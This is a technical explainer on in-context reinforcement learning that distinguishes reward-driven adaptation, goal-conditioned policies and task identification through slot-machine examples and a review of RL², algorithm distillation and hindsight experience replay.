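# Reward-driven adaptation, goal-conditioned policies and task identification: how to tell them apart

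## What are the three kinds of agent, and why do they look alike?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. An agent trained on one task usually does well only on that task. Researchers have also trained single agents on many tasks, hoping the agent will do well on whichever task it gets next without further training.

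An agent that does well on a task may be learning it on the spot, from the rewards that its actions bring. It may instead be following a description of the goal that someone gave it. Or it may have practised the task before and only needed to work out which one it was facing. These abilities fail in different situations. An agent that can only recognise old tasks may be no use on a new one, and an agent that follows a description will go wrong if the description is wrong. On the tasks an agent trained on, though, its results may not show which ability it is using.

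### The basic terms

An agent chooses actions using its *policy*, a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of each available action a in the current state s. A *task* is an environment together with a reward function. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) lists its components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the states in which an attempt can start, and a rule that assigns a reward to each action in each state. Two mazes that differ only in where the treasure is are therefore two tasks in the same *task family*.

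An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return within an episode. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the episode's rewards, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

A *lifetime* is one or more episodes over which the task stays the same and the agent keeps its memory. For one such agent, described in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment resets between episodes but the agent's internal state carries over, so what the agent found out in the first episode is available in the second.

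The agents at issue here are neural networks, and a network's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training changes the weights. With *fixed weights* that process is over, and any improvement has to come from somewhere else, namely from the input. A pocket calculator doesn't change inside either, and it still shows a different total when there is one more number to add. The growing input is the *context*, a record of what the agent has observed and done and what rewards followed. In the notation of *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the context at step t is the list C = ((s₀, a₀, r₀), …, (sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)). It starts empty and gains one entry with every action. (Some of the literature uses the word differently. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the context is a property of the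 environment, which a policy may either receive explicitly or have to estimate from past observations.)

### An example with three arms

Take a slot machine with three arms, where each pull pays either 1 or nothing. The two training tasks differ only in which arm is the good one.

| Probability of a payout | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Task B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

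Each pull is a one-step episode, and a lifetime is a hundred pulls on the same task. During training, half the lifetimes use task A and half use task B. Arm 3 is never the good arm in training, so a task in which arm 3 gives the most reward would be a *held-out task*, one that the agent can encounter only in a test.

The state doesn't help the agent tell which task is running, because it faces the same three arms in both. A policy that depends only on the state might always pull arm 1, which averages 90 payouts per hundred pulls in task A and 10 in task B. Always pulling arm 2 reverses the two numbers. Averaged over both tasks, no such policy gets more than 50 payouts per hundred pulls, even if it mixes the arms. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a single policy for several environments needs some input besides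 the current state to tell them apart. The three kinds of agent differ in what that extra input is.

In **reward-driven adaptation**, the action depends on the state and the history of rewards, π(a | s, C). A simple agent of this kind pulls each arm ten times in a trial period, then stays with the arm that gave the most rewards. In task A, the trial period gives an average of nine rewards from arm 1 and one from each of the others. The agent then pulls arm 1 for the remaining seventy turns, which brings its average total to about 74 rewards. The chance that the trial period ends in a tie or favors the wrong arm is below 2 in 100,000. In task B, the same procedure leads to arm 2.

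A **goal-conditioned policy** chooses its action from the state and an explicit description of the goal, written π(a | s, g) in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025). *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) credits the setting to Kaelbling in 1993 and Schaul and colleagues in 2015. In the example, g is the number of an arm. A person or another program enters 1 in task A and 2 in task B, and the trained policy pulls the arm with that number on every turn, for about 90 payouts. Rewards shaped the weights during training, but the finished policy has no input for rewards, so whoever enters g must already know which arm is good.

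In **task identification**, the policy π(a | s, b) makes the action depend on the state s and a *posterior over tasks* b, which holds the probability of each trained task given what the agent has observed so far. In the example, b is two numbers that add up to 1. The agent starts at 0.5 for each task and tries arm 1. By Bayes' rule, a payout raises the probability of task A to 0.9, and a miss lowers it to 0.1. The agent then pulls arm 1 while A is the more probable task and arm 2 while B is. It gets 89 or 90 payouts in a hundred pulls and never pulls arm 3.

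### Why success does not separate them

By the thirty-first pull, barring very bad luck, all three agents are pulling arm 1 in task A and arm 2 in task B. An observer who sees only which arm each agent settles on can't tell how it came to choose that arm.

The totals differ, 74 against roughly 90, but most of that gap comes from the inefficient rule of pulling each arm ten times, so a slow start is not a reliable sign of an agent that learns from reward. *Meta-training*, which trains an agent over many tasks so that it adapts quickly to each, favours weights that waste fewer pulls. If the only tasks in training are A and B, it favours weights that ignore arm 3 and switch after very little evidence.

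In theory, the resemblance should become very close. Beck and colleagues treat the task's identity as a hidden part of the state. The best policy can then depend on the whole history or on a summary that keeps everything relevant to acting well, and the posterior over tasks is one such summary. So if A and B are the only tasks, a reward-driven agent that performs as well as possible does no better than an ideal task identifier, and the two pull the same arms except when there are ties. Good training on a short list of tasks therefore removes the differences an observer would look for.

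The definitions also overlap. In the slot-machine example, rewards are the only evidence about which task is running, so the task-identifying agent uses them too, and in a loose sense its improvement is also driven by reward. But the agent that tallies payouts will come to favour any arm that has a run of successes, whereas the task identifier can only shift probability between A and B, neither of which leads it to choose arm 3. If the tasks differ visibly, say in the colour of the machine, a task identifier might not need rewards.

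*In-context reinforcement learning* (ICRL), the usual name for the research area, means getting better at a task as the context grows, without any change in weights. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, count an agent as doing ICRL when a model with fixed parameters uses its interaction history to infer the task's hidden structure and choose better actions. The tallying agent and the task identifier both meet this definition, so the term doesn't distinguish them. The goal-conditioned policy doesn't meet it, because it is as good on its first pull as on its hundredth. Run and Ding also propose pairing the same observation with different contexts and checking whether the policy changes in the direction the contexts imply. Suppose one record shows arm 1 giving a reward nine times in ten and arm 2 once in ten, and another record shows the reverse.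 The goal-conditioned policy pulls the same arm after either record because it ignores them, while the other two agents switch arms. The check therefore identifies the goal-conditioned policy but doesn't show how the other two use their histories.

This ambiguity has come up with real agents. The early ICRL systems, from 2016 onwards, did well on tasks similar to their training tasks but generalised poorly beyond them. Moeini and colleagues report one hypothesis, that the trained network matches the present task to the most similar training tasks and acts as if it were facing one of those. They present this as a conjecture, and it is consistent with the record of agents that visibly improved from episode to episode but could not generalise far beyond their training tasks.

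### A two-way classification

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) sorts trained models into four groups, based on whether they improve as they see more examples and whether they work on tasks they have not seen before.

| | No improvement with more examples | Improvement with more examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on seen tasks only** | Task memorisation | Task identification |
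| **Works on unseen tasks too** | Zero-shot generalisation | General-purpose learning |

A model that has memorised its training tasks does well on them immediately but fails on other tasks. A model that identifies tasks improves as it sees more examples, but only on tasks very similar to those it was trained on. A model that generalises zero-shot succeeds on an unseen task before seeing any examples. A general-purpose learner improves with examples on both familiar tasks and significantly different ones. Kirsch and colleagues found that models moved from memorisation to task identification to general-purpose learning as the number of training tasks grew.

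The grid shows that the problem with the slot machine is a general one. On seen tasks, identification and general-purpose learning both produce a score that climbs as evidence arrives, while memorisation and zero-shot generalisation both produce a score that is high from the start. Results on seen tasks can therefore show at most which column a model belongs in, and finding its row requires testing it on an unseen task.

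Kirsch and colleagues designed the grid for supervised learning, where a model sees inputs with their correct answers, called labels, and then has to label a new input. They made their tasks from collections of images, such as handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. Applying the grid to agents that act takes some care.

A label gives the right answer whatever the model guessed, but a payout gives information only about the arm the agent pulled, so an agent that never tries arm 3 gets no evidence about it. If the agent's score stays flat on a task where arm 3 is the good one, the cause may be that it didn't explore. It might have learned from a payout on arm 3 if it had seen one. The grid has no separate place for this case.

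Memorisation also differs between the image tasks and the slot machine. A scrambled image can reveal which task it came from, and Kirsch and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier could fit many such tasks when shown one image at a time with no examples. The slot machine looks the same in A and B, so a pure memoriser cannot tell them apart.

Reward-driven adaptation belongs in the general-purpose cell only when it works on tasks very different from the training tasks. The tallying agent can find any of three arms, which the task identifier cannot, but this is far less general than the learning Kirsch and colleagues described, which carries over to entirely different datasets.

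Putting a goal-conditioned policy in the zero-shot cell is an interpretation, because the grid has no place for an input that describes the goal. That input gives the policy information that the other models have to extract from examples. The placement is reasonable if the policy can handle goals that were absent from its training. A policy that has only learned a separate response to each trained goal fits better under memorisation, and testing on the trained goals cannot distinguish the two.

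### One agent can do all three

Each agent described so far adapts in only one way, but a trained system may combine several. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that adapt without weight changes and notes that new evidence in the context can specify a command, identify a familiar routine or teach an unfamiliar rule. In one of its examples, an assembly robot learns a new order of parts from a demonstration and discovers by touch that a part fits more tightly than expected. The same model may do both, using the same kind of input.

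The same mixture can occur with the slot machine. An agent might receive the hint "arm 1" and start there. After several misses it gives up the hint and switches to arm 2, as it would in task B. When arm 2 also keeps failing, it tries arm 3, finds that it pays, and stays. Within one lifetime this agent has followed a goal, wrongly recognised a practised task and learned something new from reward. Had the hint been right, it would have stayed on arm 1 throughout, and an observer could reasonably have called it a goal-conditioned policy. The three labels are therefore safer to apply to a stretch of behaviour under stated conditions than to the agent as a whole.

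## How can an agent improve from reward while its weights stay fixed?

An agent with fixed weights can adapt by updating a memory. To tell the slot-machine tasks A and B apart, it needs to remember only one number, m, which starts at 0. The agent adds 1 to m after a payout on arm 1 or a miss on arm 2, and subtracts 1 after a miss on arm 1 or a payout on arm 2. It pulls arm 1 unless m is negative. This counter is a complete task identifier because it determines the probability of task A, 9ᵐ/(1 + 9ᵐ), which is 0.9 at m = 1 and about 0.99 at m = 2.

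An agent can learn the value of each bandit arm from reward by storing a payout estimate v for each arm. After every pull, it moves that arm's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward r, using the rule v ← v + 0.1(r − v), so a reward of 1 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.55. The update rule stays the same for the agent's whole lifetime, and only the stored estimates change.

A *recurrent neural network* carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step, it computes the new hidden state from the old one and the latest input, using a rule set by its weights. If training finds weights that make this rule a good way of learning from rewards, the network will keep learning after training ends.

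### Recurrent agents

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained networks of this kind, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, published a closely related method at the same time. At each step the RL² network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over from episode to episode while the task stays the same, and resets when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights to maximise the reward summed over a whole lifetime instead of a single episode. (Duan and colleagues' word for a lifetime is "trial", and Wang and colleagues' word is "episode".)

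Scoring an agent on its total reward over a lifetime gives it a reason to explore. One of the tasks in Wang and colleagues is a machine with eleven arms. Ten of them give fixed rewards, 5 for one arm and 1 for the other nine, and the position of the best arm changes from lifetime to lifetime. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount encodes the position of the best arm. An agent scored only on its next pull should avoid the eleventh arm, which gives 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random pick among the others. But over a lifetime of five pulls, starting with the eleventh arm yields an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, while searching through the other ten yields an average of only 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then stayed on the arm that gave 5.

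Even during training, the weights change too rarely to account for this improvement. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL² as updating the weights once every K episodes on a task, so any adaptation between updates has to happen in the hidden state. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, which uses a similar network as a model of the brain, keeps the weights fixed for sessions of 500 trials, so any learning from one trial to the next has to happen in the network's activity.

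None of this settles whether the agent is adapting to reward or identifying its task. Duan and colleagues explain their method by noting that the agent must act on its belief about which task it is in. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network trained to its optimum mimics the Bayes-optimal policy, which makes the best possible use of the posterior over tasks.

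### How well the learned rules work

Duan and colleagues drew the payout probability of each slot machine arm at random between 0 and 1, so there was no short list of tasks to memorise. They compared the trained network with hand-designed methods for this problem. Thompson sampling draws a payout rate for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index gives each arm a score, and pulling the arm with the highest score is Bayes-optimal when the game goes on forever and later rewards count for less. The numbers are average total rewards.

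| Machine | Random pulls | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matches the designed methods on short games but does worse than the Gittins index on the longest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index itself. So the network could represent a better learning rule than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

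RL² also led early and fell behind later on small random tasks with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes it collected a reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best designed method. Over a hundred episodes it collected 1,913.7, against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² leads early because it settles on a strategy sooner. A task of this type has 140 unknown quantities, too many to estimate in ten episodes, but the designed methods keep exploring anyway.

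Duan and colleagues' last test was a first-person maze with a target in a random place. The maze and target stayed the same for two episodes. On new mazes, the agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, although it occasionally forgot where the target was and searched again. When they let it continue, it took between 42.6 and 43.9 steps in episodes three to five. The agent had learned to use one earlier visit, which was all its two-episode training required, and further experience of the maze didn't help.

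Wang and colleagues examined how such a network uses its rewards. They trained one on two-armed machines for 20,000 lifetimes of a hundred pulls each, set the learning rate to zero, and tested it on 300 new machines. The best of their networks beat Thompson sampling and did somewhat worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward input and left the other inputs in place, performance fell to chance. This was expected, since only the rewards distinguish a good arm from a bad one, but it rules out the possibility that another input revealed which arm was better.

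In a second set of machines, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1. The easiest version had one arm at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, so there were only two tasks, the same as A and B without the third arm. Networks trained on those two tasks also did well when the probabilities could take any values that added up to 1. Identification would be enough to explain their success on these new tasks. If arm 1 pays 0.7 of the time, the evidence soon favours task A, and pulling arm 1 is the right response. On machines with independent arms, where a payout on one arm isn't evidence about the other, these networks did worse than networks trained on independent arms.

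Another experiment varied how quickly the payout probabilities drifted within a lifetime. Wang and colleagues fitted the updating rule v ← v + α(r − v) to the network's choices and found that the learning rate α was higher in lifetimes with fast changes. The network could infer the speed of change only from its rewards. So a network with frozen weights can adjust how strongly it reacts to new rewards. The fit wasn't perfect, which suggests that the network uses a different rule from this simple formula.

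### The two-step task

The best-known result in Wang and colleagues uses a task from neuroscience. The agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y otherwise, and the second has the opposite odds. In each lifetime, one state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent has to discover which is which.

*Model-free* and *model-based* learners respond differently when the second action leads to X, its less likely outcome, and X gives a reward. A model-free learner only strengthens whatever action came before a reward, so it will repeat the second action. A model-based learner uses knowledge of where actions lead, so it will switch to the first action, which reaches X more often. The trained network switched, although a model-free algorithm had trained its weights. When the reward input was withheld,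 the network performed at chance.

The result shows that the learned procedure can differ from the procedure that produced it, but it is weaker evidence for planning. There are only two tasks, "X pays" and "Y pays". After a payout at X, a task identifier would favour "X pays" and take the first action, because that action worked in training whenever X was the good state. It would show the same switch without any look-ahead. Wang and colleagues also point out that the pattern could have other explanations.

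Their experiment with pictures is harder to explain by a stored list of tasks. In each lifetime the network saw the same two photographs ten times, in changing positions, and choosing the same one always brought a reward. The photographs used in testing were ones it had never seen. After a single choice, the successful networks picked the rewarded photograph every time, whether or not the first choice had been right. They can't have recognised the photographs, but they could carry over from training the structure of the problem, in which the same picture is rewarded throughout a lifetime. Even with the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs reached the highest possible score.

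### Algorithm distillation

In their check with the Gittins index, Duan and colleagues had trained a network to imitate the choices of an existing learning method. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) built a general method on this kind of imitation and gave in-context reinforcement learning its name.

*Algorithm distillation* has two stages. The first trains a separate, ordinary agent on each of many tasks, with weights that change in the usual way, and saves everything it observes, does and receives. The result is a *learning history*, which runs from the agent's first random steps to its final good policy. The second stage trains one *transformer*, a network that reads a sequence and can draw on any earlier entry in it, to predict each action in the histories from what came before. Its loss is

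L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

where n runs over the tasks, h is the history up to the previous step, o is the current observation and θ stands for the transformer's weights. If the model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Rewards enter as part of the history, but the loss gives no credit for collecting them.

A model trained only to imitate can still improve if it imitates learning histories, in which the recorded agent's actions get better over time. To predict those actions well, the model has to infer from the context how far the agent had progressed, then predict the slightly better behaviour that followed. In a test, the context starts empty and fills with the model's own actions and their rewards. At each step, the model predicts what a learner with that record would do next and takes that action.

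For this to work, the context has to span several episodes. The recorded agent barely changes within one short episode, so a model that sees only one episode can predict the agent's actions well by copying a constant policy. It would also lose whatever the previous episode had revealed about the goal. Laskin and colleagues trained models with contexts of different lengths and found that near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. The first signs of learning appeared with contexts about one episode long, probably because a context of that size still holds most of the previous episode when a new one begins. Moeini and colleagues also cite a proof that a model with a single trajectory in its context cannot improve on the policies in its data without strong assumptions.

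### Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door

Laskin and colleagues wanted tasks that an agent cannot solve from observations alone. *Dark Room* is a 9 by 9 grid with one goal cell. The agent observes its own position but not the goal. It starts each episode in the centre, has 20 steps, and can move in four directions or stay put. Each step on the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. A harder version has a 17 by 17 grid and gives the reward only once per episode.

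In *Dark Key-to-Door*, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and it earns a reward of 1 for each. It starts in a random cell and has 50 steps. The key and door can each be in any of 81 cells, which gives 81² = 6,561 tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. A third environment, *Watermaze*, replaces the grid with a three-dimensional pool in which a hidden platform can be anywhere, and the agent sees only images.

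The training data were 2,000 learning histories for the dark environments and 4,000 for Watermaze. For each test, Laskin and colleagues drew a task, froze the transformer's weights and recorded its return over 1,000 episodes, or 160 in Watermaze. The average return over a hundred runs rose across episodes in every environment. In the dark environments, it ended at the same level as the return of RL², which had trained by acting in the environments for a billion steps. In Watermaze, it ended within 13% of RL²'s return.

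The transformer also needed fewer steps than the agents whose histories it had learned from, although those agents ended up performing slightly better. It needed fewer steps partly because each source agent in the dark environments consisted of a hundred copies that acted in parallel and shared what they learned, but each copy's history was recorded separately. A single record therefore shows faster progress than one copy could have made from its own experience alone, and the transformer learned to progress at that pace. Laskin and colleagues got a similar gain from a source agent with one copy by keeping only every tenth episode of its history.

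To find out whether the learning histories mattered, they trained a second model in the same way but only on expert behaviour, which they call *expert distillation*. It had the same architecture, multi-episode context and access to rewards. In Dark Room, the hard version of Dark Room and Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or fell. Experts walk straight to the goal, so the data contained no examples of the searching that a new task required. The model improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where a random start sometimes put it next to the key.

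In a further comparison, Laskin and colleagues filled both models' contexts with episodes from a source agent at some stage of its training, from nearly random to nearly expert, and then let the models continue. The expert model continued at roughly the level of those episodes. The algorithm-distillation model improved from every starting level until it was close to optimal. Both models could evidently infer a policy from the context, so the difference must come from what training had taught them to do next.

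### Why training can produce a learner

Moeini and colleagues divide later work by how it trains the network. *Supervised pretraining* imitates recorded actions, as algorithm distillation does, and *reinforcement pretraining* maximises reward, as RL² does. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, consider the results of supervised pretraining unsurprising, because the model is trained to behave like a learning algorithm and then does so. They cite a 2024 proof of this by Lin and others. Reinforcement pretraining is more puzzling, since it trains the network only to choose good actions or make good predictions, yet the trained network seems to run a learning algorithm.

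Their mathematical case study concerns *policy evaluation*, the problem of predicting how much reward a given policy will collect from each state. The classic solution is temporal difference learning, which moves a state's estimated value towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If a list of numbers φᵢ describes the i-th state in the context and w·φᵢ is its estimated value, one round of updates is

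wₗ₊₁ = wₗ + Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ + γ wₗ·φᵢ₊₁ − wₗ·φᵢ) φᵢ

In ordinary learning, w would be the agent's weights. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that a simplified transformer with suitable fixed weights carries out one such round in each layer. In that transformer, w exists only while the input is being processed, and l is the layer number.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang also prove that, with those fixed weights, the prediction error shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows without limit, and that no other weights achieve a lower pretraining loss. The first proof assumes that the context lists every state with its expected successor, whereas a real agent would have only the states it happened to visit.

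This makes learning in the context one of the best possible solutions to the training problem, but other weights could reach the same loss by other means, and training isn't guaranteed to find this solution. The result is also about predicting rewards, while an agent in Dark Room has to choose actions. There is still no explanation for such agents, and Moeini and colleagues list as an open problem why recent networks generalise further than the early ones.

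Some attempts to make these agents more reliable also use value estimates. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports that an algorithm-distillation model in Dark Room sometimes has one bad episode and then stays bad for several more. The paper attributes this to the noise in a single episode's return. It therefore trains the transformer to predict both the next action and the recorded agent's average return at that stage of the recorded agent's training. At test time, the model adds its prediction of this average return to the context at every step, so that later steps can use it.

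The effect is real but varies by puzzle type. On six types of small grid puzzle, with 20 unseen tasks each, the paper reports how often an episode's return was at least 5% lower than the previous episode's. In one type the share fell from 4.9% to 0.2%, in another only from 15.8% to 13.2%, and in a third it rose from 3.7% to 5.2%. Setting the written value to zero, or freezing it, lowered returns on both puzzle types tested, so the model does rely on it. A version that learned to predict the value but never wrote it into the context also did worse than the full method.

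The written value adds no information, because the model computes it from the same history. In training, the value reflects how competent the recorded agent was, so it may mark how far learning has progressed and lead the model to act as an agent at that stage would. The paper favors interpreting it as a signal for assigning credit to actions, by analogy with standard reinforcement learning methods, but acknowledges that the two are not formally equivalent.

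### What a rising curve establishes

Rising returns under fixed weights do not always prove that the record of rewards caused the improvement, although that is the obvious explanation. The slot-machine network in Wang and colleagues also received the number of the current pull, so it could in principle have changed its behaviour based on that number instead of the rewards. An agent in a maze might get higher returns in later episodes because it searches more cells, without having learned anything about where the target is.

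A short calculation rules this out in Dark Room. If a policy ignores its rewards, its movements cannot depend on where the goal is. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of the 81 cells, the policy has a 1 in 81 chance of standing on it at each step, whatever route it takes. Its expected return is therefore 20/81, or about 0.25, in every episode. An agent that knows the goal and walks straight to it gets about 16. If an agent's curve climbs well above 0.25, the agent must be using its rewards.

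This inference is less clear in other environments. In a version of Key-to-Door from *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024), the episode ends as soon as the agent opens the door, and the agent then reappears in a random cell. The agent could infer from this jump that it had found the door, even if it never saw the reward. Only a test that changes the reward but not the jump would show which of the two the agent uses.

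A rising reward curve also doesn't show what rule connects rewards to actions. In their main experiment, Zisman and colleagues used the method of algorithm distillation but generated the training records without a learning algorithm. Their demonstrator in Dark Room knew where the goal was from the start. Its actions were all random at first, and the share of random actions then gradually fell, so the record looked like learning although the demonstrator learned nothing. A transformer trained on such records for 65 goals still improved from episode to episode on the other 16.

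Even when the demonstrator never stopped making random moves, the transformer averaged 14.08 per episode on the unseen goals, while the best demonstrator in that data averaged 6.36. By the same reasoning as before, a policy that ignores rewards cannot average more than 20/16 = 1.25 on 16 different goals, so the transformer must have been using them. But it cannot have copied a reward-based learning rule from the demonstrator, because the demonstrator had none. The data had to show progress at a suitable pace. In Key-to-Door, a demonstrator that improved over 2,000 episodes gave better results than one that took 200 or 10,000.

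Several different rules would produce the curves that Laskin et al. and Zisman et al. report. The transformer might update a value for each cell, as a conventional learner does. It might keep a probability for each possible goal and rule out the cells that gave no reward. Or it might wander until it receives a reward and then return to that cell, a shortcut that critics of Dark Room consider sufficient.

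Averaging over lifetimes hides the difference further. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance of finding the goal in each episode, and once it has found it, earns a return of 16 in every later episode. Within each lifetime, its return jumps once from 0 to 16. If the episode of discovery counts as a full success, the average returns over many lifetimes are 3.2, 5.8, 7.8 and 9.4 in the first four episodes, which looks like gradual learning on a graph.

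## What does a policy with an explicit goal input do, and when does it need reward?

In Dark Room the agent has to search because it doesn't know where the goal is. A goal-conditioned policy would receive the goal's coordinates as an extra input, so it could walk straight there in its first episode and earn about 16, with nothing left to find out in later ones. Training it is the hard part, because one network has to produce a different route for each of the 81 possible goals.

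### One value function for many goals

An ordinary value function V(s) estimates how much reward the agent will collect from state s onwards. It holds for a single reward function, so 81 goals would need 81 value functions. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) replaces these with one network, V(s, g), that takes the goal as a second input. In the simplest case, the goal is a state. Entering g earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other step earns 0. On a grid with a discount factor of 0.9, a cell one step from the goal has a value of 1, a cell two steps away 0.9, and a cell three steps away 0.81. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value therefore takes a shortest route to g. Changing g changes the values and the route, but not the network's weights.

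The network can learn these values from experience with the update

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α (r_g + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g))

where Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a in state s when the goal is g, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate, and γ drops to 0 once the agent reaches g. The reward r_g needs no outside judge, because the training program can compare s′ with g. One step between two cells can thus update the values for all 81 goals, whichever of them the agent was heading for.

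Schaul and colleagues distinguish a goal, which changes only the reward, from a task, which may also change how the environment responds to actions. A goal input therefore covers only some of the ways tasks differ. A robot given the right target coordinates may still fall because the floor is more slippery than in training.

### Learning from failed attempts

The update can do little to improve the policy if the agent almost never reaches its goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets −1 for every step that misses the target and 0 for reaching it. Fifty bits have 2⁵⁰ possible states, about a million billion, so an untrained agent gets −1 on almost every step and cannot tell a good flip from a bad one.

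*Hindsight relabelling* stores each episode a second time with a goal that the agent did reach. Suppose an agent with three bits starts at 000 and should reach 111.

| Step | State before | Bit flipped | State after | Reward if the goal is 111 | Reward if the goal is 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | first | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | second | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 110 | first | 010 | −1 | 0 |

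With the original goal, every reward is −1. The training program sets the goal input at all three steps to the final state, 010, and recalculates the rewards. Step 3 is now a success, and the network learns that flipping the first bit of 110 leads to 010. Further updates pass some of step 3's value back to step 2. The route is longer than necessary, since flipping the second bit at the start would have produced 010 immediately, but the network can learn the shorter route from other episodes.

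Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, not what those actions do. Flipping the first bit of 110 gives 010 whatever the agent was aiming for. But the learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions the agent chose for another purpose.

The deep Q-network, a standard off-policy method, solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. On three simulated robot tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck and lifting a box to a point in the air), another standard method failed completely without relabelling and solved all three almost perfectly with it. The best version replayed each step with four or eight states from later in the same episode. Using more than eight worsened performance because too little of the data was original experience. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based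 Learning*, reports a similar trade-off after adding relabelling to AlphaZero, an algorithm that searches possible future moves before acting. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled samples and became less stable with too many.

### Acting without reward

As in the slot-machine example, reward affects only the weights, and the finished policy has no input for it. Andrychowicz and colleagues took the box-lifting policy from the simulator and ran it on a physical robot. Its inputs were the positions of the gripper, box and target and the distance between the robot's two fingers. The network that had learned to predict reward was not used on the robot. The policy succeeded in two trials out of five and failed in the others because of small errors in the estimated position of the box. After retraining in simulation with random errors of that kind, it succeeded in all five. More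 trials on the robot would not have improved the policy, since it had fixed weights and no memory of earlier trials.

A policy without a reward input can still correct a mistake. If the box slips, its new position becomes part of the state, and the robot reaches for it again. The robot would have made the same movement if an episode had started with the box in that place, so the correction doesn't show that it learned from the failure.

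The slot machine gives no such help, because its state never changes. If someone enters "arm 1" as the goal in task B, where arm 2 is the good one, the agent pulls arm 1 on every turn, even if arm 1 never gives a reward. An agent that adapts to reward would eventually try something else, which is why some tests use a goal that conflicts with the reward.

Even training may not need a reward from the environment. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a set of benchmark tasks whose training data consist of recorded states and actions, with no rewards. Three of the six methods it tests calculate their own reward from whether a recorded state matches a chosen goal. The simplest of the six, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, uses no reward. It treats a later state in a recording as the goal and trains the network to copy the action the recorded agent took on the way there.

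### A description or only a label

The "1" in the slot-machine example could describe an outcome, or it could be an arbitrary name for a behaviour from training. Suppose the agent moves a mechanical hand along a rail, with arm 1 at 10 centimetres, arm 2 at 20 and arm 3 at 30, and the goal input g is the position of the arm to pull. After training on goals 10 and 20, the policy may have learned to move the hand to g, or to move it to 10 if g is below 15 and to 20 otherwise. Both rules give perfect results on the two training goals, so testing on those goals cannot show which rule the policy learned. Testing with an input of 30 can, because only the first rule takes the hand to arm 3.

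The prospects are worse if the input is a list of three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen arm and a 0 for the others. In training, the third number is always 0. The weights that multiply it then have no effect on the output, so ordinary training leaves them at their random starting values. When the third number is set to 1, those weights affect the output for the first time, and the agent's response depends on chance.

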